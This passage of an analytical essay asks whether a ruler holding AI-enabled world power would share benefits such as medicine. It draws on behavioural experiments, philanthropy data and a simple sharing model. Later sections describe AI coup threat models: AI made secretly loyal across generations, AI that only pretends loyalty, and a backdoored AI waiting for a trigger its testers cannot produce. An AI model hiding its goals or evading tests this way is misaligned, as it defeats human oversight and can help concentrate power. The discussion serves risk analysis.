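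In the open version, the victim could see what the partner had done. Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions, mostly in the early rounds and in the last one, when the victim could no longer retaliate. In the hidden version, a random process also destroyed some of the money, so the victim usually couldn't tell whether the partner was responsible. Students destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions in this version, and destroyed about a fifth of the total amount they could have.

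Abbink and Sadrieh think many of the students who destroyed money enjoyed it. They also mention that students may have wanted to come out ahead of their partners, or expected their partners to attack and struck first. The 39.4% may partly reflect this fear of attack, because partners stayed together for eight rounds. *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (2009) reports a later experiment in which people played only once and destruction had a cost. People still destroyed significantly more when chance might have destroyed the money anyway, so a possible excuse seems to make cruelty easier even when nobody can retaliate.

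The pattern holds beyond a few Dutch classrooms. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. With no prospect of financial gain, people destroyed others' money in about 30% of cases and burned on average 20% of the maximum. The rate was 60% in games built around feuds and 14% in games where people first had a chance to cooperate and could then punish each other.

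Several of the findings are relevant to rulers. People who started with an advantage destroyed less, which fits the students who stopped being jealous once they were ahead. People also destroyed less when others were watching and when the procedure was fair. In the 51 studies of money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, they destroyed less when it cost them something and were harsher towards people outside their own group. A ruler would have the advantage, but would also lose nothing by being cruel, could keep the cruelty secret, and would almost by definition be dealing with outsiders.

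The 30% is probably too high as an estimate of everyday malice. In many of these games, destruction is the only thing players can do, and a bored student may press the button to see what happens. Generosity also depends on the options available, so the same person might well be kind in one experiment and nasty in another. When an experiment with nearly 200 people added the option of taking money from the other player, far fewer of them gave any, though not all of them took as much as they could.

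### From five dollars to five billion lives

Some differences between a student with $5 and a ruler with a solar system make sharing more likely, and others make it less likely. The most encouraging difference is the size of the benefit to others. Some people who would deny a stranger a $3.50 lunch for amusement would surely not let children die by withholding a cure. But people often respond weakly to the number of people affected, and a ruler may feel little more for eight billion outsiders than for eight.

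Students in the laboratory also have to choose one of two options, so the stranger has about an even chance of being helped by a student who is indifferent. An indifferent ruler can leave the question undecided for centuries, and outsiders would then get nothing.

Another limitation is that experimenters assign the role of chooser at random, which is not how people become rulers. The experiments are good evidence that most people have some goodwill towards strangers, that a minority show none in small matters, and that some will do harm for free, but they don't show which of these people will end up in charge.

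### What the richest people give

The very rich are closer to the ruler's position, because they can help thousands of people without noticing the expense. Forbes calculated in 2023 that the 400 richest Americans had given more than $250 billion to charity over their lifetimes, less than 6% of their combined net worth of about $4.5 trillion. Forbes counts only money that has reached charities, not pledges or money still in the donors' own foundations. The combined net worth of those on the 2025 list was about $6.6 trillion, so their lifetime giving would have had to reach roughly $370 billion to keep the same proportion.

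The 6% figure suggests that most billionaires care far more about their own projects than about strangers, and writers on AI often quote it as proof that wealth doesn't make people generous. But 6% would pay for a lot in a very rich economy, where Bostrom and colleagues' basic income for everyone would take only 5%.

An average is a poor guide to what a single ruler would do, though. If one billionaire in ten gave away 51% of their fortune and the other nine gave 1%, the average would be 6%, but a billionaire picked at random would probably have given 1%. Most giving also doesn't go to the people who need it most. A ruler who gave 1%, and spent nine tenths of that on museums and their old university, would leave 0.1% for everyone else. That would be just enough to give everyone an excellent life in the richest state Bostrom and colleagues imagined, but not in a poorer one.

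Billionaires also have reasons to hold back from giving that a ruler might not have. Much of their wealth is in companies they want to control, and giving away shares can reduce their voting power. Many plan to give more when they die, since they can't use the money after that, but a ruler who expects to live for thousands of years has no death in the near future to plan around.

*Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy, 2015) reports experiments with Dutch people who had at least €1 million in the bank. The millionaires gave more to poorer people than participants did in any earlier study of the kind. They also gave more when the recipient was powerless than when the recipient could punish an unfair offer. This is encouraging for outsiders who can't threaten anyone. But the sums were trivial to the millionaires, and they knew researchers were studying them.

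Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) avoided the second problem by deliberately misdelivering envelopes, some visibly containing money, to rich and poor households in a Dutch city. Rich households returned more of them, but mainly because they had more money. Once the researchers allowed for the pressures of poverty, they found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others. If that is right, becoming rich doesn't make people care much more or less about others, and a ruler's generosity would depend on the person they already were.

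### Does power make people selfish?

Power may affect a person's character more than wealth does. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) made some participants leaders who decided how much everyone in their group would earn. A leader could choose an option that raised their own pay and reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders did this more often if they had more followers or more options to choose from. In the second, with 240 people, those who had scored as more honest behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time.

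This is fairly good evidence that power corrupts leaders when they benefit from acting selfishly. The leaders gained from each selfish choice, whereas a ruler with limitless machines would lack that temptation. Nobody seems to have run the most relevant experiment, in which leaders with more or less power decide whether to give followers something without losing anything themselves.

Power may also affect different people differently. *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found that feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour in people who cared little about being moral, and with less in people who cared a great deal. On this view, power lets people do more of what they already wanted to do, so we can infer little about any one ruler from the average effect.

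Attempts to repeat research on social class and generosity give reason for caution about the whole field. Piff, Kraus and colleagues (2010) reported in *Having Less, Giving More* that people of lower social class were more generous to strangers, and the finding became a popular example of how privilege makes people selfish. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) found mostly the opposite in large surveys from several countries, with people of higher class more likely to donate, volunteer and help. Stamos, Lange and colleagues (2020) ran two preregistered replications of part of the original research and found no reliable link between class and generosity.

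The evidence that high status by itself makes people selfish is weak. The evidence that power does so is better, but it concerns choices where people gain by being selfish. Neither shows that an ordinary kind person who gained control of the world would stop wanting sick children to recover. The larger worry is that whoever gains control would not be an ordinary kind person.

### Who would end up ruling?

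In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025), a researcher at Forethought, compares takeover by an AI with takeover by a person who uses AI. He argues that people vary enormously in how kind they are, and that those willing to seize the world for themselves are likely to be among the least kind. He expects many of them to have *dark triad* traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy). He adds that people are more likely than AI systems to do terrible things out of sadism or revenge. He leans towards thinking that human takeover would be worse, though he calls his note rough. MacAskill also worries that people who grab power tend to be ruthless.

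A small calculation shows how strong this kind of selection can be. Suppose 1% of people who are in a position to seize power are ruthless. Each of them is 20 times as likely as anyone else to try and twice as likely to succeed, so each is 40 times as likely to end up ruling. The chance that the ruler is ruthless is then

**(0.01 × 40) / (0.01 × 40 + 0.99) ≈ 29%**

If AI made the attempt so easy and bloodless that ruthless people were only four times as likely to end up ruling, the chance would fall to about 4%.

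The essay *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives some support to both numbers. It points out that most fanatics who came to power, such as Lenin and Mao, did so through violent coups or revolutions. Such people are certain they are right, willing to die for the cause, and untroubled by terror, which helps in a violent struggle. But the essay accepts that AI could let people seize power mainly by manipulation, with very little bloodshed, and that this would widen the range of people who might try. It concludes that fanatics and malevolent people might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup.

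Seizing power would also take different skills. A general who plans a coup has to win over colonels and be ready to shoot former friends. Someone who took over with loyal machines would need access to the most advanced systems, enough technical judgement to trust them, and the patience to keep a secret. None of this requires cruelty or kindness. One old safeguard would disappear, because a person too unpleasant to attract followers would no longer need them.

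Davidson makes another point about AI systems that seems to apply to people too. Whether someone seizes power depends a great deal on how much they respect laws and other people's freedom, and less on what they want to do with it. Someone who wants to cure every disease has a motive to take over, as does someone who wants palaces. Scrupulous people would therefore be filtered out of the group who take power, leaving both selfish people and well-meaning people with few scruples. A well-meaning ruler of this kind might share medicine on the first day but never give anyone a vote.

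Heirs are a partial exception, since they can come to power without seizing it, so ruthlessness would matter less. But an heir brought up in a palace may not have met many outsiders.

It also matters whether a ruler is driven by greed or by hatred. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists the ten deadliest cases of deliberate mass killing since 1800 and judges that fanaticism was a major cause of eight. The exceptions were the First World War and the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, which the essay attributes mainly to greed. The list depends on debatable decisions about what to count and how to group it, but the distinction between greed and fanaticism is still useful. Leopold's agents brutalised people to make them collect rubber. A ruler whose machines supplied everything would have no such motive, but could still act from hatred, which doesn't depend on what the victims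 can produce. In the discussion of the essay, one of its writers similarly argues that a pure conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer for ever, whereas a fanatic may.

Greedy people may therefore be less dangerous to outsiders when helping is free, but fanatics may be more dangerous, because cheap technology also lets them harm people without giving anything up.

### Would people create a hell?

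Some of the most disturbing evidence on malice comes from a survey in the same essay. In it, 3,082 adults in six countries rated how far they agreed with several statements, including "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it", in order to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They were also asked whether they would create a system that makes "deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", and whether they wanted the world to have one.

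The essay counts only people who agreed, chose "Forever" (the longest option) when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. The results cover the 1,084 people who passed checks for attention and honesty.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
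| We should have a system of endless pain for the deserving | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The claim that "a tenth of people want to create a hell", as the survey is sometimes quoted, therefore roughly matches the figures for Britain, America and Pakistan. One objection is that a few people in any survey will pick the most outrageous answer as a joke, and that such similar figures in three such different countries look suspicious. Random clicking can't explain the figures, because only about 4% of people who clicked at random would be counted. They would agree with the statement three times in seven, choose "Forever" once in eleven, and almost always put the slider at 1% or more. The survey's analyst also says that the results hardly changed when she put back everyone the checks had removed.

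Jokers are harder to rule out, because they pick the extreme answer every time. People who wanted to create hell tended to score higher on a test of sadism, with a correlation of 0.25, and on several questions about fanaticism, which suggests that many of them weren't joking. But these links are modest, and jokers could produce them by giving outrageous answers to those questions too.

The checks also removed almost two thirds of the participants. The participants were online volunteers rather than a cross-section of their countries, and the translated statements may not mean the same thing in each language. The biggest problem is that it is easy to agree with a statement about evil people. Most who agreed have probably never thought about what "for ever" means, and might be horrified if a machine offered to act on it.

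The survey question was about people who deserve punishment, so even at face value the answers don't show that a tenth of people bear ill will towards outsiders in general. Somebody who wants to torment murderers may also want free medicine for everyone else. But many respondents had large numbers of people in mind. More than half said that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserves unbearable pain for ever, and a quarter said at least 7%, or more than 550 million. A ruler with such views might share generously with most outsiders and torment the rest.

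How much this matters depends on how many people mean what they say and whether they are more likely to gain power. If 12% of people would really create a hell, and they were five times as likely as others to become ruler, the chance of such a ruler would be about 41%. If only one in a hundred of that 12% would go through with it, the chance would be about 0.6%. Surveys can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, because nobody who answered them had the power to do what they said.

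## How the incentives change when no rival is left

Every ruler so far has had to fear enemies abroad or rivals at home, and those who survived them still grew old and died. Someone who ruled the whole world with loyal machines might escape all of these limits. That would remove some of the reasons to withhold the benefits of technology, but also most of the reasons to share them.

### From one country to the whole world

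In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought describes three developments that could let a tiny group seize power, even in an established democracy. The first is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. For example, during a tense dispute with a rival country, an army might rush to buy robot soldiers and train them to obey both the law and the head of state. If nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict, the robots may carry out an illegal order, such as one to occupy parliament.

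A second danger is that the head of an AI company could tell its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. Each generation would pass this loyalty on to the next, until secretly loyal systems were running the army's weapons. Researchers have already built AI systems that hide their real goals until they get a chance to act on them.

The third is exclusive access to the most capable AI. One person with millions of superintelligent systems could develop new weapons without human engineers who might report the plan. The plotters might not need most of the army's robots, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.

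If this happened in the country that led the world in AI, the new ruler might be able to take over the rest of the world. Forethought's note on world government lists things that the first project to reach ASI could perhaps do quickly, including automating 99% of the economy, disarming every other military power without bloodshed and seizing the resources of space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also says that almost all global power could end up with one country, company or person. It describes some slower routes too, in which a company with a temporary lead files patents on an enormous scale or uses its influence to shape regulations that keep it ahead.

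Anyone trying to get this far would face serious obstacles. Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government to succeed, because a government can watch a company that is becoming very powerful and take control of it. Other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts that the leader needs to make chips. Almost everyone would also lose if a tiny group held all the power, including many people who are powerful now. Rose Hadshar, whom Qureshi interviewed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, considers this the strongest objection to her own worries. But she thinks people might first lose their economic importance and their sources of reliable information, and then find it hard to notice or resist a seizure of power.

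### Why such a ruler might last

Governments usually fall because foreigners defeat them, their leaders die or their own people turn on them. Finnveden and colleagues consider whether these things would still happen to a ruler with AGI and no military equal. Foreign defeat is the easiest to rule out, because no rival would be strong enough to inflict it. Nazi Germany, which its supporters sometimes called the Thousand-Year Reich, lasted twelve years because it lost a war.

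Medicine might prevent death from old age, but this would probably prolong dictatorships less than one might expect. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has studied data on political leaders, estimates that without ageing the average dictator would rule for only about four years longer than the typical twelve or so. Most dictators lose power to the people around them before old age can remove them. When one dies in office, the system usually survives. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a summary of research in the *Journal of Democracy*, explains that the remaining insiders have a strong reason to agree on a successor because they want to keep their privileges.

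The people around the ruler are therefore the main threat, and automation directly reduces that threat. A revolt can succeed because soldiers join it or stand aside. This could not happen if machines that reliably obeyed the ruler replaced the soldiers. A revolt can also succeed because the population is strong enough to defeat loyal soldiers. To prevent that, the ruler would need to know what people were planning.

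Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting roughly a human brain's worth of computing power cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, giving each of eight billion people a full-time AI guard would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At the fastest rate, the guards would cost about $2.3 trillion a year a decade later, and a fully automated economy would be much larger than today's.

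A ruler might not have to watch people so closely. Finnveden and colleagues think it would probably be enough to stop outsiders from acquiring very destructive weapons and from leaving for parts of space the ruler does not yet control. They doubt the ruler would need to censor ideas, because the opinions of people who cannot threaten anyone are harmless.

They think an institution that already dominated the world might last for trillions of years if its AI reliably kept the goals people gave it.

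### The sharing condition without rivals

If a ruler really is this secure, the political risk of sharing, p, falls almost to zero. This is true even for the goods that ordinary autocrats suppress most, such as a free press, because organised people still could not defeat the machines. The ruler would have to withhold only a few things, such as weapons and AI that can design them. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* suggests letting the public benefit from superhuman medical researchers that create new drugs but cannot help anyone make a biological weapon.

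The ruler's return on sharing, G, also falls, because a ruler who needs neither workers nor soldiers gains little from sharing except praise. The opportunity cost, C, of providing a basic minimum is tiny, though it is larger for a ruler who hates to see others catch up or who wants every star for a grand project.

With p and G both close to zero, the ruler shares if wB is greater than C. The decision then depends mainly on w, the weight the ruler gives to other people's welfare. We can follow one benefit through several stages to see how this differs from an ordinary autocrat's position.

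Suppose the ruler's machines discover a cure for ageing. The ruler would lose 100 by losing power, gain 0.5 in goodwill by curing everyone else, and give up other things worth 0.1 to organise the treatment. A ruler who still needs workers would gain another 1, because people who stay young can keep working.

| Ruler | wB | G | C | pL | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling security, p = 3% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | −1.6 | Withhold |
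| Entrenched, p = 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.9 | Share |
| Automated but not fully safe, p = 0.5% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | Withhold |
| Singleton, p = 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.4 | Share |
| Singleton with no goodwill, p = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | Withhold |

The numbers are illustrative, and different ones would give different answers. The first two rows match the pattern Acemoglu and Robinson found, in which entrenched rulers accept changes that less secure rulers block. In the third row, machines have replaced the workers but have not yet made the ruler completely safe. This ruler faces the same risk as the entrenched ruler but no longer gains anything from healthy workers, and so withholds the cure.

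A singleton with some goodwill shares, but by a smaller margin than the entrenched ruler. It would accept up to 0.4% of added risk from sharing, compared with 1.4% for the entrenched ruler. The singleton needs nobody, while the entrenched ruler needs workers, so the singleton must feel safer before the same amount of goodwill leads it to share. With no goodwill, a loss of 0.1 from sharing is enough to make the singleton refuse, and eight billion people are then left to grow old.

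### The years before the ruler is safe

A future singleton would probably have to pass through less secure stages first, with different incentives at each. At first it needs other people's consent. Forethought's note warns that countries outside the leading AI project might steal its technology or attack it if they expected it to become a world government. The note therefore recommends giving these countries major benefits and credible reassurances. At this stage sharing can make a future ruler safer, so p may be negative.

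The ruler is most tempted to withhold benefits after taking power but before removing every threat. Some generals may still command human troops, and another country may be only months behind in AI. A ruler who falls at this point may be executed, and also loses the chance to rule the world for centuries. Both p and L are therefore large. Even if this stage lasted only twenty years, about a billion people would die at today's rate before the cure reached them.

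The systems the ruler builds in those years may also outlast the danger. Frightened rulers might forbid outsiders to study medicine, train their machines to treat every crowd as a threat, and tell their AI advisers to put the ruler's safety before everything else. These measures stay in place until someone decides to undo them. In the example of the cure, a singleton gains only 0.4 by sharing. If dismantling the old system took 0.5 in effort and embarrassment, the ruler would lose 0.1 overall and would leave it in place, even though the same ruler would have shared the cure if the old system had never existed.

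Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant group need not make everything permanent at the start. It could make itself stable for a few decades, then for a few centuries, and decide on its long-term aims along the way. They also think it possible that almost nobody would want to build an institution whose goals its makers could never change. A ruler who stayed free to change goals could still reverse the harsh decisions of the early years.

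However, AGI could speed up both invention and politics so much that a single year would contain many upheavals. Human leaders who only wanted to stay in power for a normal lifetime might then have to make their position extremely stable very quickly, before they had thought about much else. During these years, an enforcer set up before the takeover could still hold the ruler to a promise to share.

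### Would security make a ruler kinder?

Writers on AI have recently argued about what a person would do with perfectly secure power. The optimists think that most people, including most of those now in power, would eventually use it well. They believe history makes absolute power look worse than it is, because no ruler has ever really had it.

Optimists argue that fear explains much of the cruelty of past rulers. A king who lost his throne might see his family tortured, so he had a strong reason to crush possible rivals early. They attribute much of the rest to need. Russian nobles in the last years of serfdom lived off their serfs' work, and the optimists say most of these nobles were greedy rather than sadistic and demanded the most from their serfs when facing ruin. A ruler with a loyal ASI and no rivals would have neither motive.

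Ignorance has also killed a great many people under dictatorships. In 1959, the party chief of the Ryazan region promised Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple the region's meat production. Officials met the target by slaughtering so many animals that production collapsed afterwards. Subordinates had good reason to promise too much and hide the results. An honest ASI with nothing to fear from Khrushchev could have told him at once that the plan would fail.

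Without these pressures, the optimists say, the ruler's treatment of other people would depend entirely on what the ruler wanted, and slight goodwill would be enough to benefit them. The ruler would only have to instruct the ASI to make people's lives better, not design a health service or give up a palace.

Secure power might improve a ruler's character over time. People behave better when they feel safe, and if they feel safe for long enough they may become better people. The ruler would have centuries to think and an ASI that could answer almost any question truthfully. When critics called the ruler a tyrant, the ruler could ask the ASI whether they had a point. Self-deception would be harder than it is for most people, because a ruler who wanted flattery would have to order the ASI to provide it and would remember doing so. Few people could hold a grudge for centuries, and most would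 rather be remembered as a hero than a villain if both were equally easy.

One proponent puts the chance of a good or very good long-term outcome at 90–99%, and the risk of a very bad one at 1–10%, mostly from the possibility that a truly sadistic person takes control. The proponent admits that these are guesses. They assign very little probability to outcomes in between, such as a ruler who does nothing for outsiders but never sets out to hurt them. Even the 10% figure may be too low if ruthless people are much more likely than others to seize power.

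The same proponent would prefer that nobody built such powerful AI yet, but argues that one ruler may be less dangerous than a world in which everyone has an AI that can design weapons, because defences would have to work against every new weapon and somebody would eventually use one they couldn't stop. Opponents reply that defences would improve too, since a stronger AI elsewhere could cure an engineered disease or shoot down an assassin's drone. Even if concentrated power is the lesser evil, the ruler need not be generous.

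Opponents also point out that Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly in the same years, and conclude that rulers treat people worse when those people have less power to object. But Leopold also wanted rubber from the Congo, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the Congolese having less power and how much from his greed. They also cite the early United States' treatment of Native Americans, which is closer to the case of a ruler who does not need people's labour. Even so, the settlers wanted the land, and a ruler with the resources of the solar system might not want anyone's land.

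A better objection is that the ruler might care about someone other than us. A person with unlimited technology could create new beings who were more beautiful, amusing or grateful than we are, or could choose a few favourite humans and neglect the rest. The ruler's kindness would be real, but it wouldn't help a farmer in a distant province. The ruler might also want to improve everyone according to a religion or ideology, and use the technology to change people who didn't want to change.

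Opponents doubt that an AI adviser would prevent any of this. Rulers have usually preferred people who agree with them, so they may choose an AI that does the same. Even an honest adviser has to decide what to bring up and how to describe it. One AI might keep pointing out contradictions in the ruler's moral views, while another might suggest, perhaps correctly, that the ruler would be happier as a devout follower of some faith. Either could change the ruler a great deal over a century without lying. A ruler's final values may therefore depend on how engineers built the adviser as well as on the ruler's character.

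Comfort could also make a ruler complacent. People often rethink their lives because something has gone wrong, and nothing need ever go wrong for a ruler with an ASI. A three-year-old who got everything they asked for, and grew up only if they asked to, would be unlikely to become a wise adult. The ruler may keep meaning to help the rest of humanity but never do it.

A lazy ruler might never give the order, however long they rule. Suppose that each year the ruler has a 1% chance of ordering the ASI to help everyone, and a 2% chance of making some other change, perhaps to their own mind, after which they would never give the order. The chance that they ever give it is then one in three.

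The optimists can reasonably answer that outsiders only need a ruler who already cares about them slightly and gives one order. Someone with ordinary feelings could do this in the first week, without making any moral progress. Complacency is therefore a much stronger objection to the hope that rulers will become wise than to the hope that they will share medicine. Ending disease is also one of the more obvious things to do with unlimited power.

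The answer is less convincing about freedom. A ruler who is safe from assassins may still care very much what people think. Such a ruler could win admiration by making everyone healthy and rich, but could also control what children learn, or have the ASI alter people so that they felt nothing but admiration. Some people also enjoy being feared. A ruler who wants others to submit has to give that up to leave them free, and greater wealth doesn't make the sacrifice any smaller.

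Evidence from actual rulers can't settle this argument, because no ruler has ever been completely safe from rivals. The optimists are probably right that removing fear and need would make many rulers kinder. The claim that it would make nearly all of them good is much less plausible, and a bad ruler could never be voted out.

### Is a singleton ever free of rivals?

The argument from security applies only if the ruler has no rivals and knows it. A small ruling group may contain rivals from the start. Five people who share control of an ASI could each fear that the other four will exclude them. One might oppose free medicine because it would make the person who proposed it popular. A single ruler avoids this problem, but may still depend for a while on the engineers who understand the machines. Forethought expects that AI could eventually replace even the supporters who helped with a coup,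 so those supporters have good reason to worry before they are replaced.

The children of an ageless ruler may resent waiting forever to take power, but an angry son can do very little if the machines obey only the ruler. He becomes a threat if the ruler lets him command the machines too, perhaps as a precaution against accidents.

Distant colonies could also become rivals. An order sent to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take more than four years to arrive, and a revolt on the far side of the Milky Way could go on for tens of thousands of years before anyone on Earth heard about it. Finnveden and colleagues think a singleton could still hold together if every expedition carried AI systems with the same unchanging goals and rules for settling differences between colonies. A ruler who sent independent-minded people instead couldn't be sure they would stay loyal, and so might give outsiders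 medicine, houses and any amount of entertainment but refuse them starships.

The most serious potential rival is the ruler's own AI. Forethought notes that plotters might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and the coup could appear to succeed until the AI took power for itself. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because it can move across borders and develop unpredictably. Secret police who can frighten people into confessing may have no way to frighten a program. Autonomous AI would also leave the state with many unemployed and angry citizens.

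*Algorithmic A-Legality* treats it as largely settled that rulers will fail to control such systems, whereas Finnveden and colleagues are more hopeful. But even thousands of staged tests might not expose a disloyal AI, because it might wait for a signal that its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a certain enormous number. Finding the factors may be practically impossible, but once somebody supplies them, the AI can check them by multiplying. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising an AI more closely whenever it receives a kind of input that nobody has tested.

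A disloyal AI endangers the ruler, but this is usually not a reason to withhold medicine, because p in the sharing condition is only the risk that sharing adds. If there is a 20% chance that the ruler's AI guards will rebel whether or not a farmer in a distant province has a clinic, that 20% does not count against the clinic. Sharing would add to p only if healthy or educated outsiders made the rebellion more likely, for example by helping the AI. Much the same is true of quarrels within a ruling group, so a singleton can be in serious danger even when sharing adds almost nothing to it.

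Rulers may not see it this way, because p is the ruler's own estimate, and someone who has just survived a plot may become suspicious of everyone. With the numbers for the cure, an imagined risk of just half a percent is enough to change the decision. Good information from an honest AI would help, but a ruler who suspects the AI may not believe its report that the farmers are harmless.

### When the ruler and the rivals stop ageing

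A cure for ageing differs from most other benefits because it changes how much the ruler has to lose. The ruler can take it whether or not anyone else does, and might then rule for a very long time. Suppose a year in power is worth 1, and an ageless ruler has a 1% chance of losing power each year. The ruler can then expect about 100 more years in power, which gives the L of 100 in the table.

If better guards cut the yearly danger to 0.01%, the expected reign rises to about 10,000 years and L to 10,000. With the same goodwill and opportunity cost, the singleton would refuse to share if doing so added more than 0.004 percentage points to the chance of losing power. Making a ruler safer therefore lowers p but raises L, so the ruler becomes more willing to share only if p falls faster than L rises. This doesn't matter if p is exactly zero, but a real ruler could probably never be sure of that.

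A ruler who cared mostly about the next decade might be more willing to share the cure than one who planned for the next ten thousand years. Somebody who valued each year of power 5% less than the year before would value even an endless reign at only about 20 years' worth of undiscounted power, and would accept an added risk of up to 2%.

The cure would also lengthen the lives of people who want the ruler's job. At present they can sometimes wait for the ruler to die, as a young heir can. *Alternation through Death* points out that Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who took over the Soviet Union at 68 and 73, had short, peaceful terms and died in office, while Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over at 54, faced a coup. Three leaders are weak evidence, and Gorbachev's reforms and the country's collapse explain much of his trouble.

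The dictators whom rivals are waiting to replace are already older than they used to be. According to Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He considers better medicine as one possible explanation.

If a leader never aged, a deputy could no longer expect to take over when the leader died of old age. A deputy of 50 who was denied the cure for aging would have perhaps thirty years to seize both power and the cure, and might feel there was little to lose by trying. With the cure, the same deputy could wait several centuries for the guards to make a mistake. It isn't obvious which deputy would be more dangerous, so a ruler with human deputies might have trouble deciding whether to treat them. Deciding whether to treat a farmer in a distant province would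 be easier, since a thousand extra years would bring the farmer no closer to power.
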